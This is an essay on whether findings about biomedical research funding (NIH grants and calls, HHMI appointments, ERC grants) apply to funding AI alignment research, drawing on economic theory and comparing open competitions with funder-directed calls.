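# Does evidence on biomedical research funding apply to AI alignment research?

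## The biomedical findings, alignment research and the question of transfer

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, reliably do what people intend. The philanthropies, governments and AI companies that fund it must decide, like every funder of science, whether to choose the topics or leave them to the researchers, how many years of money to promise, and what to do when a project fails. Economists have studied how such choices turn out, mostly with data from three funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private American philanthropy that supports biologists and medical scientists. The European Research Council (ERC) is the European Union's fund for basic research in all fields.

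Alignment research is too young to have a comparable record, so a funder who wants evidence has to rely on results from these older institutions. Few people have published arguments about whether those results apply to alignment research.

### How the four kinds of funding work

The R01, NIH's standard grant, funds "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project" by a named investigator (NIH, *Research Project (R01)*). The investigator picks the topic and can apply through a parent announcement, a standing invitation that supplies the forms but specifies no scientific area. Outside scientists judge the proposal's merit, and an advisory council then reviews it. Staff at one of NIH's institutes, each of which covers particular diseases or organs, draw up a funding plan. The institute's director makes the final decision, as thirteen directors and acting directors explain in a joint statement (Adams,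 Aklin and colleagues, 2026, in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*).

An R01 grant lasts one to five years, after which the holder must compete for renewal, and many lose. In *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, Haggerty and Fenton (2018) followed 1,496 scientists who won their first R01-type grant from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57% had won new funding of that type. New investigators drop out of NIH-funded research fastest four to five years after the first award, about when a first grant runs out. R01 holders therefore have good reason to want publishable results well before the grant ends.

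In a request for applications (RFA), NIH chooses the topic before researchers apply. NIH's grants policy (*2.3.5 Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*) defines an RFA as a call for applications "in a well-defined scientific area to accomplish specific program objectives". NIH sets money aside for the call, estimates how many awards it will make and usually convenes a special group to review the applications. Applicants design their own projects, but only within the areas the institute has defined, so NIH does not count the proposals as investigator-initiated, according to guidance for applicants from NIAID, its allergy and infectious diseases institute. Winners often receive an R01, so the money lasts about as long as it would in the open competition. But NIH usually issues the call only once, so a grantee who wants to continue typically has to enter the open competition.

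NIH also has milder ways to signal what it wants. A program announcement can describe an area of interest, but NIH normally treats the resulting applications as investigator-initiated and reviews them alongside all others. In *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025), NIH launched lists of subjects it would like to see studied, and it sends interested applicants to its broad announcements. So even within one agency, how much say the funder has over the topic varies.

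NIH has recently moved toward the milder end. *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 800 active funding opportunities at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch, who oversees NIH's grants to outside researchers, argues that narrow calls can keep scientists from proposing unexpected ideas, and adds that some drew few or no applications. This is an administrator's rationale, not a measurement of what the calls achieved. The count also covers announcements of every kind and doesn't measure how much money moved.

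HHMI funds people instead of projects. An HHMI investigator keeps a laboratory and an academic post at a university but becomes an employee of the institute, which covers salary and research costs for seven years at a time. The investigator decides what to work on and may change direction during the term. Candidates must have held an independent faculty position for at least seven years, so they already have a research record. An advisory panel of scientists and HHMI's scientific leaders choose them in an open national competition. According to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*, each of the 26 receives roughly $11 million over the term.

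An HHMI appointment can continue indefinitely, subject to a review each term. HHMI's scientific leaders decide based on a panel's assessment, according to *Investigator Program*, UT Dallas' summary for its faculty. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*, a scientist who does not pass keeps some support through a two-year phase-out, remaining on HHMI's payroll and able to look for other money. NIH makes no such general promise to an R01 holder who loses a renewal, though the acting director of its neurology institute, writing with Adams and colleagues, mentions bridge funding "for certain circumstances".

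An ERC grant resembles an R01 more than an HHMI appointment. The researcher proposes a project in any field, and panels of independent experts judge it. For the 2027 competitions, ERC (2026) sets maximums of €1.5 million for a Starting Grant, open to researchers up to ten years past the doctorate, €2 million for a Consolidator Grant, and €2.5 million for an Advanced Grant, which is for established researchers. All three run for up to five years, and a grantee can take the money to another institution. Renewal works differently from NIH's because a researcher may hold only one Starting Grant and one Consolidator Grant in a career. To continue with ERC money, the researcher has to win a different kind of grant with a new proposal.

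Some of these rules have changed since economists gathered their data. HHMI lengthened its terms from five years to seven in 2018, as reported in Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. About half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff in review scores above which they funded nearly every proposal. NIH ended that practice from January 2026, and directors now weigh the reviews together with priorities, career stage and geography (NIH, 2025). Even applying an old NIH result to the NIH of 2026 therefore requires a little extrapolation.

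### Three comparisons that answer different questions

The studies of these schemes compare different things, and only one of the comparisons varies who chooses the topic. Grouping them all under "freedom for scientists" would obscure these differences.

| Comparison | Who picks the topic | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| HHMI appointment and R01 | The researcher, in both | Length of support, tolerance of failure, tie to a project |
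| NIH targeted call and open competition | NIH in the call, the researcher in the open competition | Choice of topic, along with reserved money and special reviewers |
| ERC winners and losers | The researcher, in both | Whether the applicant received the grant |

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) matched HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists and found that the HHMI group produced more hits and also more flops. Both groups had chosen their own subjects, but HHMI funded its investigators for longer, did not demand early results and left them free to drop a line of work. HHMI also selected its investigators by its own criteria, and the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of selection from the effect of the funding terms. A funder that copies only one of these terms, such as the longer funding period, cannot assume that it will get the whole effect.

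The HHMI result does concern direction to some extent, because an R01 holder has promised a particular project and an HHMI investigator has not. It bears on whether a funder should let researchers change course after the money arrives. It gives no information about what happens when the funder names the subject at the start, because neither HHMI nor the R01 competition did that. Whether to pick the subject is a separate decision from how long grants should last and how much failure to tolerate. A philanthropy could accept the finding and still offer seven-year, failure-tolerant appointments to people who agree to work on a subject it has picked. It could also run an open competition for one-year grants.

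NIH's targeted calls, known as requests for applications (RFAs), provide the relevant comparison for the dispute over directed and undirected funding. Economists can use them to study how much money it takes to draw scientists to a subject they would otherwise have left alone. However, each RFA has its own budget, and usually its own reviewers and competitors, so a difference in results may not come from the choice of topic alone. The scientists who apply are also likely to be those whose work was already close to the subject.

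In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to the ERC, using its records from 2007 to 2013, when it funded about 4,400 of some 43,000 applications. They asked whether the panels favoured applicants with a history of novel work, and whether winners went on to do more novel work than unsuccessful applicants did. The results were disappointing for a scheme founded to back risky research. But every applicant had proposed their own topic, so the study tests how one bottom-up scheme selects people and what its money does for them. Its results are not evidence in favour of funders who set the agenda.

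### Alignment research, its funders and its size

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". The work ranges from mathematics to experiments on language models. Some researchers look for training methods that give a model the intended aims. Others work on interpretability, tracing the computations inside a model, or build tests of whether a model behaves differently when it has a chance to evade oversight.

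The institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million with public, philanthropic and corporate backers. They include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which also employ alignment researchers directly. The fund offers grants of up to £1 million, and in some cases more. The £27 million would support about three investigators for one term at the rate HHMI paid the cohort of 26. The ERC's main competitions for 2027 have a budget of roughly €2.7 billion, about ninety times the size of the Alignment Project's fund.

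Total spending across the whole field is hard to estimate because AI companies pay their own alignment staff out of larger research budgets, and an outsider cannot easily tell where alignment ends and ordinary product work begins. The number of people is easier to estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. If the technical group kept growing at the fitted rate of 21% a year, it would reach somewhat above 700 by late 2026. The count includes computer security, robustness and the testing of models for misuse, so fewer people work on alignment itself.

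Some people in alignment research call the field preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that a field's members do not yet share a set of problems, methods and standards for judging results. People disagree about whether this describes alignment research in 2026.

### What it takes for a result to transfer

A finding can be correct about the scientists in a study (internal validity) without holding for other people (external validity). Matching HHMI and NIH scientists more closely would give a more trustworthy estimate of what HHMI did for its investigators, but it would not by itself make that estimate more informative about people who study language models.

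Transfer here means using a policy's measured effect in one setting to predict its effect in another. For example, a biomedical study might estimate the effect of lengthening grants from four years to seven. An alignment funder can use that estimate to predict the effect in alignment research only to the extent that the differences between the two fields leave the effect unchanged, or change it in a way the funder can predict.

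A moderator is a feature that changes the size or direction of an effect. Career stage appears to be one in the ERC data, where Veugelers and colleagues found some sign that grants encouraged novel work among early-career scientists and none among established ones. Many differences between two settings are not moderators. The fact that biologists use mice and alignment researchers use computer chips is not enough reason to expect longer grants to help only one group. The difference would matter if, for instance, experiments on chips failed so much faster that a researcher could recover from a bad idea within an ordinary grant.

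Anyone who rejects the biomedical evidence therefore has to explain how a difference between the fields changes the effect, and in which direction, rather than just list differences. Anyone who accepts it has to defend the assumption that the fields do not differ in any factor that substantially changes the effect. The direction of an effect may also carry over when its size does not. Knowing the direction may be enough for a funder choosing between three-year and seven-year grants, but a funder deciding how much extra to pay to bring people to a named topic also needs to know the size.

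Five differences between biomedical and alignment research could plausibly affect whether the biomedical findings transfer. One is that alignment researchers may not agree on what the field's problems are. An NIH panel can score an immunology proposal because its members broadly agree on what a good experiment would look like, but the members of an alignment panel may not agree on that.

The fields also differ in size. Over eight years, the single NIH institute that Haggerty and Fenton studied gave first R01-type grants to more than twice as many people as worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. In so small a field, funders often know their applicants, and the roles overlap. For example, the advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus include Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, which does this kind of research.

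Funders may also have shaped the agendas that researchers bring to them. If a handful of organisations paid for much of a field's growth, the topics researchers choose to propose may already reflect what those organisations like to fund, so open and targeted funding would differ less.

The object of study also changes faster in alignment research. The human immune system will be the same at the end of a five-year grant as it was at the start, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. The last difference is the timeline, meaning the expected time until AI can do most or all of the work that now needs human experts. HHMI can wait seven years to see whether an investigator's idea works, but a funder who expects such AI in three years has to consider whether a result in year seven would still be useful.

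## The case that the findings carry over: fund people and give them time

Someone can accept all five differences between the fields and still argue that the HHMI result applies to alignment, because it comes from an incentive that isn't specific to biology. Researchers who will lose their money after one failed project have a reason to avoid projects that are likely to fail, whether they study mice or language models. If that is right, secure funding should produce more exploration in any field. Exploration should also be most valuable where researchers have not yet worked out what the problems are.

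### Who makes the argument in alignment

In *Alignment Fellowship*, a donor proposes paying about three people for two years each to work on "whatever they see fit". The donor thinks that researchers who must keep reapplying for grants bend their work towards what others can easily judge, and that a version of this "is doing huge damage to academic science". In effect, the donor claims that the two settings share a problem. One person who replied had already made several such grants, including about $12,000 for roughly a year of study by a mathematician who went on to discover "glitch tokens", strings of text that make a language model behave strangely. That is encouraging, but it is one success chosen by its funder. Another suggestion in the replies was to give many people a safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years.

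Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, makes a narrower case in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. PIBBSS brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Kidd gave it $25,000, partly because he thought the large funders had moved towards applied work and neglected "blue sky" research. He concedes that some of that research will probably lead nowhere, but says it could be essential if easier approaches fail. He also thinks that people who can connect theory with experiment need 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS lasts ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. He still considers MATS's mix of basic and applied work the better strategy overall, and wants PIBBSS to exist alongside it.

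OpenAI gave a related reason for its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, saying it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches outside the leading AI companies. That is a reason to fund a variety of researchers, which a funder could do with short grants.

Kidd and the donor argue from experience of the field, not from the HHMI study. The reasoning that would connect that study to alignment comes from economic theory.

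### Why it matters what happens after the first failure

Manso set out the theory in *Motivating Innovation* (2011), mainly with company managers in mind. In his model, a person works for two periods and in each can use a known method (exploitation), try a new one (exploration) or slack off. Everyone knows how often the known method succeeds, but the only way to learn how often the new one does is to try it.

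Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one has an estimated 40% chance of success, which would rise to 80% after a success and fall to about 13% after a failure. A researcher with secure funding can try the new method, keep it if it works and otherwise return to the known one. The expected number of successes is 0.40 in the first period, plus 0.40 × 0.80 and 0.60 × 0.50 in the second, or 1.02 in total. Using the known method twice gives 1.00. Exploring is slightly better, even though the new method will probably fail, because the researcher uses it again only if it works.

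If the funder ends funding at the first failure, a researcher who explores and fails can't go back to the known method. The expected total from exploring is now 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.72, compared with 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75 from the known method, so the researcher chooses the known method.

Azoulay and colleagues extended the model to a third arrangement, in which the money is secure but the researcher must stick to one project for both periods. Someone who picks the new method must continue with it even if it fails in the first period, and expects only 0.80 successes.

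| Terms of the funding | Expected successes, known method first | Expected successes, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods, free to switch | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Both periods, one project | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Money stops at the first failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, strictly tying funding to one project discourages exploration more than the threat of losing the funding does. Real project grants are less strict. Azoulay and colleagues describe the case of Mario Capecchi, whose 1980 NIH application contained three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a way of targeting genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his NIH funding would end if he had no strong data in time. The technique worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."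 He later shared a Nobel Prize for it. So an NIH grantee could explore, at the risk of losing the laboratory, though such stories leave out people who took the same risk and failed.

In Manso's model, a new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least p / (1 + q − p), where p is the known method's success rate and q is the success rate the researcher would expect from the new method after one success. In the example this is 0.5 / 1.3, or about 38%. A researcher whose money stops at the first failure would need an initial chance of about 42%. Tolerating failure therefore changes the decision only for ideas in the narrow band between those two figures. How much a tolerant funder gains depends on how many such ideas researchers have.

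Three changes to the example make exploration more attractive, and a supporter of transfer would say that alignment has at least two of them:

- **More time.** Over five periods, a researcher who tries the new method and keeps it after an initial success expects 2.88 successes, against 2.50 from the known method. Ideas with an initial chance as low as 23% become worth trying.
- **A weaker known method.** If the established approach works only 30% of the time, the two-period threshold falls from 38% to 20%. Researchers without reliable methods give up little by leaving them.
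- **Colleagues who can copy.** Someone who spends the first period on the known method and then adopts whichever has turned out better expects 0.62 successes in the second period instead of 0.50. The explorer doesn't collect that gain, so a funder who cares about the whole field should want more exploration than individual researchers would choose for themselves.

The second point is the best argument that a field without agreed problems needs exploration most, but it rests on the assumption that researchers can tell a success from a failure.

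Under this theory, funding should still depend on results, because people may otherwise slack off. Manso's solution is to tolerate failure early and reward success late, so that someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder has to commit to this in advance, because it will be tempted to stop paying after a failure. In the model, the threat of dismissal can help or hurt exploration, because it discourages slacking but also pushes people towards the known method.

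Manso also finds that timely feedback is essential, since a researcher who doesn't learn how an idea is doing will waste time on bad ones. Nora Ammann, co-founder of PIBBSS, replied to Kidd that after its first two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects fail because no experiment guided them. Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon hardly depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day. They disagree about how fast and direct the feedback must be, and Manso's model doesn't settle that.

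Some evidence for the mechanism comes from outside biology. Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a simulated business in a laboratory. One group received a fixed wage, a second received a share of all profits, and a third received a share of profits from the second half only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. The third group explored more and was more likely to find a better strategy. Only 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the profit-sharing group ended up finding the best location, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. Manso also cites studies that found more innovation in firms whose investors tolerate failure and in places where the law makes it hard to dismiss employees. These findings make it less likely that the HHMI result is peculiar to biomedicine. But the experiment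 used a short task with a known best answer, which is very different from a research career.

### What HHMI investigators did differently

HHMI investigators are exceptional before HHMI appoints them, so comparing them with ordinary grantees would show little about the effect of HHMI's funding. Azoulay and colleagues also lacked data on the runners-up, so they compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Elite juries had chosen both groups for their personal promise. The prizes were worth only about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still had to rely mainly on outside grants, especially from NIH.

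The economists then estimated how likely each scientist had been to win an HHMI appointment, based on their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They used these estimates to give more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group, a method called propensity-score weighting. They also dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

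The other adjustment, called difference-in-differences, compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. This removes any lasting advantage one group had from the start, such as greater talent. It works only if the groups' output would have kept moving in parallel without HHMI. Their output had moved roughly in parallel before the appointments.

On the preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the 5% most cited by 55%, and the number among the 1% most cited by 97%. The gains took some years to appear. The 97% estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215%. A simpler before-and-after comparison, without the weighting, puts the increase at 44%. There is good reason to think the appointments increased the number of top papers, but much less reason to think they doubled it.

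The investigators' research topics changed too. Their papers from before and after the appointment had about 10% fewer keywords in common than the controls' papers did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their papers also used newer keywords, though this difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the economists' five estimates.

Azoulay and colleagues put particular weight on failures. HHMI investigators published 35% more "flops", meaning papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had published before, which has no obvious explanation if HHMI merely picked rising stars. But they also published more papers of every kind. In the estimates that treat the two outcomes most similarly, total papers rose by about 25% and flops by 31% to 37%, so the proportion of flops rose only a little. This makes the 35% increase weaker evidence of riskier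 research than it first appears.

HHMI's reviews resembled what Manso's theory recommends. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remaining ones after the second. Scientists with more papers, especially those with more top papers, were more likely to pass the second review, but the economists found no such link at the first. About eleven people left at that stage, so the economists could easily have missed a link. Still, the pattern fits investigators' own belief that the first review was lax and mainly checked whether they had taken on something new.

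The study has four limits, which its authors acknowledge, and each would matter to an alignment funder.

HHMI's juries may have selected scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Adventurous scientists could not just sign themselves up for the programme, because universities nominated the candidates and had few slots. But adventurous students could choose to join HHMI investigators' laboratories, which may help explain why the 73 investigators trained 83 later winners of early-career prizes, nearly as many as the 393 controls did.

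HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The study also does not show whether one lavishly supported person is worth more than several with ordinary grants, which a funder with a fixed budget needs to know. Azoulay and colleagues argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if really creative ideas are scarce.

**Talent.** Only exceptionally promising scientists can win an appointment, and the authors warn that the results may not hold for grant applicants in general.

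**Feedback.** HHMI investigators present their work to one another every year, and renowned scientists question them in person at each review. The reviews take up a lot of those scientists' time, and the authors suspect that the quality of the feedback would fall if HHMI expanded drastically.

### What happened when Europe tried it at scale

The ERC wanted the same kind of research from many more people. In its early years it told its panels that its mission was to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research, and its grants averaged €2 million. If long grants for researchers' own ideas were enough to get them to explore, we should see it in the ERC's records.

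Veugelers and colleagues studied 10,036 of the ERC's applications from 2007 to 2013, weighted to represent the whole pool. They could not see the proposals, so they judged applicants by their published papers. A paper counted as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% for novelty in its field and year. Such papers are more likely to become highly cited but also more likely to be largely ignored, so the researchers use novelty as a stand-in for risk. About 14% of applicants had published at least one highly novel paper in the previous five years.

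These applicants were less likely to win than others with similar citation records. An applicant who would otherwise have had a 10% chance of a grant had an estimated chance of about 7%. The raw success rates hardly show this penalty, because people with highly novel papers were also more likely to have highly cited ones, which the panels strongly favoured. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, and it applied even among people with top-cited papers. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also reports it for applicants outside the top host institutions.

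Two other studies had similar results. UNU-MERIT (2021) reports that researchers with a history of novel work were less likely to win grants in a prestigious Swiss programme. Veugelers and colleagues cite an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. This experiment is useful because the ERC study could not measure the novelty of the proposals themselves.

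Winning a grant did little to make researchers' later work more novel. Established researchers who won an Advanced Grant became no more likely to publish highly novel work, relative to those who lost. Early-career winners did become more likely to do so, relative to applicants who failed in the second round. But the winners' own rate rose only slightly, and most of the gap came from a fall in the rate among the unsuccessful applicants. The economists tentatively attribute this fall to a "lesson learned" that taking risks is not rewarded. Unsuccessful applicants have a reason to learn this, since about 37% of those rejected for a Starting Grant apply again.

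This complicates any claim that the scheme encouraged exploration. About half of second-round applicants lose. If rejection caused the losers' decline, the competition may have reduced its finalists' total output of highly novel work.

The early-career effect is also fragile. It disappears when the economists count the top 5% of papers as highly novel instead of the top 1%, or when they use a different measure of unusual combinations. It is significant in the physical sciences and engineering, which for the ERC include computer science, but not in the life sciences. That difference might offer some support for applying the finding to AI alignment, but a result this sensitive to the choice of measure is weak evidence.

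Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, asked instead whether winners became more productive. They had data on every applicant from the same years and compared people ranked just above the funding cutoff with people ranked just below it, who should have been almost equally good. They found no significant difference in the quantity or quality of the two groups' research up to nine years later. IZA's *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023) summarises the paper as finding positive effects only for top-ranked winners in specific fields. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any good scientist will do better work with a long grant. But near-winners may have found money elsewhere, in which case the comparison shows only that an ERC grant was no better than the alternatives.

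### The ERC's reply

The novelty study was awkward for the ERC, especially because Veugelers had sat on its governing Scientific Council. Science|Business reported the finding, which Veugelers and her co-authors attributed to overloaded panels taking short cuts, such as looking up applicants' citation counts online.

The closest thing to an answer is *Evaluation of research proposals* (Leptin, 2024), which the ERC's president published before the paper appeared in a journal. It does not mention the study but addresses the general charge. Leptin calls the phrase "high-risk, high-gain" confusing. She argues that frontier research always carries some risk of failure, but that a researcher with preliminary data showing that an exciting approach is likely to work can do ground-breaking research with a relatively high chance of success. In her view, the ERC should look for ambitious, creative and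 original work, and has no reason to value risk for its own sake.

The ERC also changed its procedures so that, from the 2024 competitions, panels give more weight to the proposed project than to past achievements, according to *ERC Scientific Council decides changes to the evaluation forms and processes*. Applicants list at most ten research outputs, which can include datasets and software, and briefly explain why each mattered. UKRO's *ERC President explains changes in the ERC evaluation procedures* reports further changes for 2026 and 2027.

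Leptin has a point that the novelty of a scientist's past work may not match the novelty of the project they propose. The new forms also make the shortcuts less tempting. But her example of a good bet, the researcher who already has promising data, is the kind of applicant NIH panels have long preferred, and critics blame that preference for NIH's caution. Someone has to pay for the work that produces the first data. The reforms may have reduced the penalty for novel records, but the published evidence only covers applicants up to 2013.

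### What long grants achieve in their own setting

The HHMI and ERC results are compatible because the schemes differed, even though both funded people for five years at a time. HHMI expected to renew most appointments and judged early results leniently. ERC grantees also had considerable freedom, but their grants ended after five years, and getting another depended on a new panel. In Manso's terms, the ERC gave people time to fail but didn't promise to reward later success. Many established ERC grantees already had secure jobs, so the grant changed their incentives less.

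The biomedical evidence supports the claim that a small group of outstanding scientists produced more top papers, and probably explored somewhat more, when HHMI funded them generously, let them change course, gave them expert criticism and usually kept them on after the first term. Part of the effect may come from how HHMI chose them. The European evidence gives little support to the broader claim that long grants for researchers' own ideas will produce adventurous research wherever a funder offers them. Panels can screen out adventurous people before they receive any money, and the prospect of facing another panel can make those who are funded cautious.

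An alignment funder who accepts that the findings carry over should therefore copy more than the length of HHMI's grants. The two-year fellowship that the donor proposed would give researchers the freedom that HHMI does, but not the prospect of renewal or regular criticism from experts. A closer copy would support a few carefully chosen people for long enough to abandon one idea and test another. The funder would judge them at the first review mainly on whether they had tried something new, and at the second on what they had found.

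## The case for calls in which the funder names the topics

HHMI lets scientists choose their own problems. The case for targeted calls starts with the concern that researchers who each pick a sensible topic may together leave important work undone. A funder who reads everyone's proposals can spot the gaps and tell newcomers what would help. Alignment funders rarely make this argument explicitly, so this section draws it partly from the economics of science and partly from the wording of the calls.

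### Why researchers' own choices can leave gaps

In *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (2016), the economist Kyle Myers, who has studied NIH's calls in detail, takes the basic argument from two other economists, Partha Dasgupta and Paul David. Science rewards whoever reaches a result first, so scientists care a great deal about who solves a problem and whether they finish a month before a rival. Society has little reason to care about either, as long as someone solves it. If curing either of two diseases would bring a Nobel Prize, scientists will crowd into work on the easier one, even if a cure for the other would do more good. By the same logic, alignment researchers would favour topics that give publishable results quickly.

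Myers also gives reasons to let scientists choose their own topics. They know best what they are good at and which lines of work look promising, and one study he cites found that biomedical scientists already respond to expected growth in the number of patients with a disease. That finding is less reassuring for alignment, because the harms that most worry alignment researchers have not happened yet, so there are no patient numbers to respond to.

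*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to draw NIH researchers to a different topic. The NIH staff who manage the calls told Myers they use them to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, when he was director of NIH's mental health institute, said calls can also support "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review". In an open competition, where applicants chose their own topics, the ERC's panels marked down those with records of novel research, even though people often associate free choice of topic with risky research. A funder can get around a cautious panel by issuing a call that has its own reviewers.

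NIH's calls also have political origins. Disease groups lobby Congress, which then asks NIH for research on particular diseases. NIH staff dilute these requests by folding them into broader calls. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, NIH asked for a vaccine as part of a call covering many dangerous pathogens. So a funder can have a wider view of the field than any one researcher and still not be neutral.

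### What alignment funders have asked for

Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety in five months. It worked with technical advisers to list 21 research areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that it thought offered "high leverage" for understanding and controlling AI. It argued that AI systems might automate most knowledge work within a few years, so developers need safety methods for systems of roughly human ability. It also argued that many of those methods would probably fail on much more capable systems, so the field needs more fundamental research too.

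Open Philanthropy explicitly invited newcomers as well as specialists to apply. Its call explained the risks for readers who had "barely thought about" the topics, and applicants had to write only 300 words as a first step. Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers switch into safety work and do well.

It marked eight of the areas as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight. It set a high bar for three others and advised applicants with a choice to go elsewhere. Those three were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The last two are close to the "blue sky" research that Kidd thought the large funders were neglecting. The high bar made this call unlikely to fill that gap, though it doesn't necessarily mean the funder thought the topics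 unimportant, since proposals for entirely new approaches may be hard to judge.

The Alignment Project's call was broader. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. It divides these into questions for particular disciplines, from mathematics to experimental computer science. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) invited people "just beginning to explore" the subject, because solving the problem would need experts who might never have considered it.

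The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then funded 60 projects, about 7% of applications, from a £27 million fund. One winning team includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

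The AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Schmidt Sciences (2026), a philanthropy that also backs the Alignment Project, ran its own call with a May 2026 deadline. Its separate research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), explains why. It compares building advanced AI to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour follows. Schmidt Sciences asks for work on why models learn the wrong goals, on better tests and training methods, and on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Fit with the agenda is one of the selection criteria. Schmidt Sciences also steers how people do the work. For instance, it warns that proposals for new tests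 are uncompetitive unless they give good reason to think the tests measure what they are supposed to.

| Call | What the funder names | Room for other topics | Grant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 areas, with eight favourites and three held to a high bar | Some, at lower priority | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Two broad challenges and a list of questions by discipline | Any project that addresses either challenge | £50,000 to £1 million |
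| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Three aims and a list of priority questions | Projects need not match a listed question but must advance the agenda's aims | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above |

All three let applicants design their own projects, as NIH's targeted calls do, but they draw looser boundaries than an NIH call, so a researcher with a good idea on a related topic has a fair chance of being eligible. This affects any comparison with the NIH evidence, because the more areas a funder lists, the easier it is for researchers to find one close to their existing work, and the less the call changes what they work on.

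### How to put a price on a change of topic

Myers needed a measure of how far a call lies from a scientist's past work. He used the algorithm by which PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, finds related articles. It compares the text of two documents, here the objectives of an NIH call and a scientist's earlier papers, and adds up a score over the topics they share:

similarity(a, b) = sum over topics of (λₐ × λ_b) / f

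Here λ reflects how often the topic occurs in each document, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. Sharing a rare topic is stronger evidence of similar work than sharing a common one. A shared topic found in 1 in 10,000 documents adds 100 times as much to the score as a shared topic found in 1 in 100, other things being equal.

To estimate how much more money scientists need to work further from their past research, he looked at which scientists applied to which calls. His data contain about 20 million scientist-call pairs, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800. Scientists were more likely to apply when the call was close to their past work and when it offered more money. Comparing how much closeness and money each raise the chance of applying shows how much extra money would make up for a call being further from a scientist's past work.

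A larger pot also attracts more rivals, which complicates this. To estimate how much competition each scientist would have expected, Myers first predicted every scientist's chance of applying, based on the size of the pot, how close the scientist's work was to the call, and the call's other known features. He then added up these predictions. Counting the actual rivals would have been misleading, because a call that is attractive for reasons the economist can't observe will draw many people at once.

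Calls mostly attract scientists whose work is already close to the topic. In one of his robustness checks, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of applying by about 17 in 10,000, while a pot one standard deviation larger raised it by about 4 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

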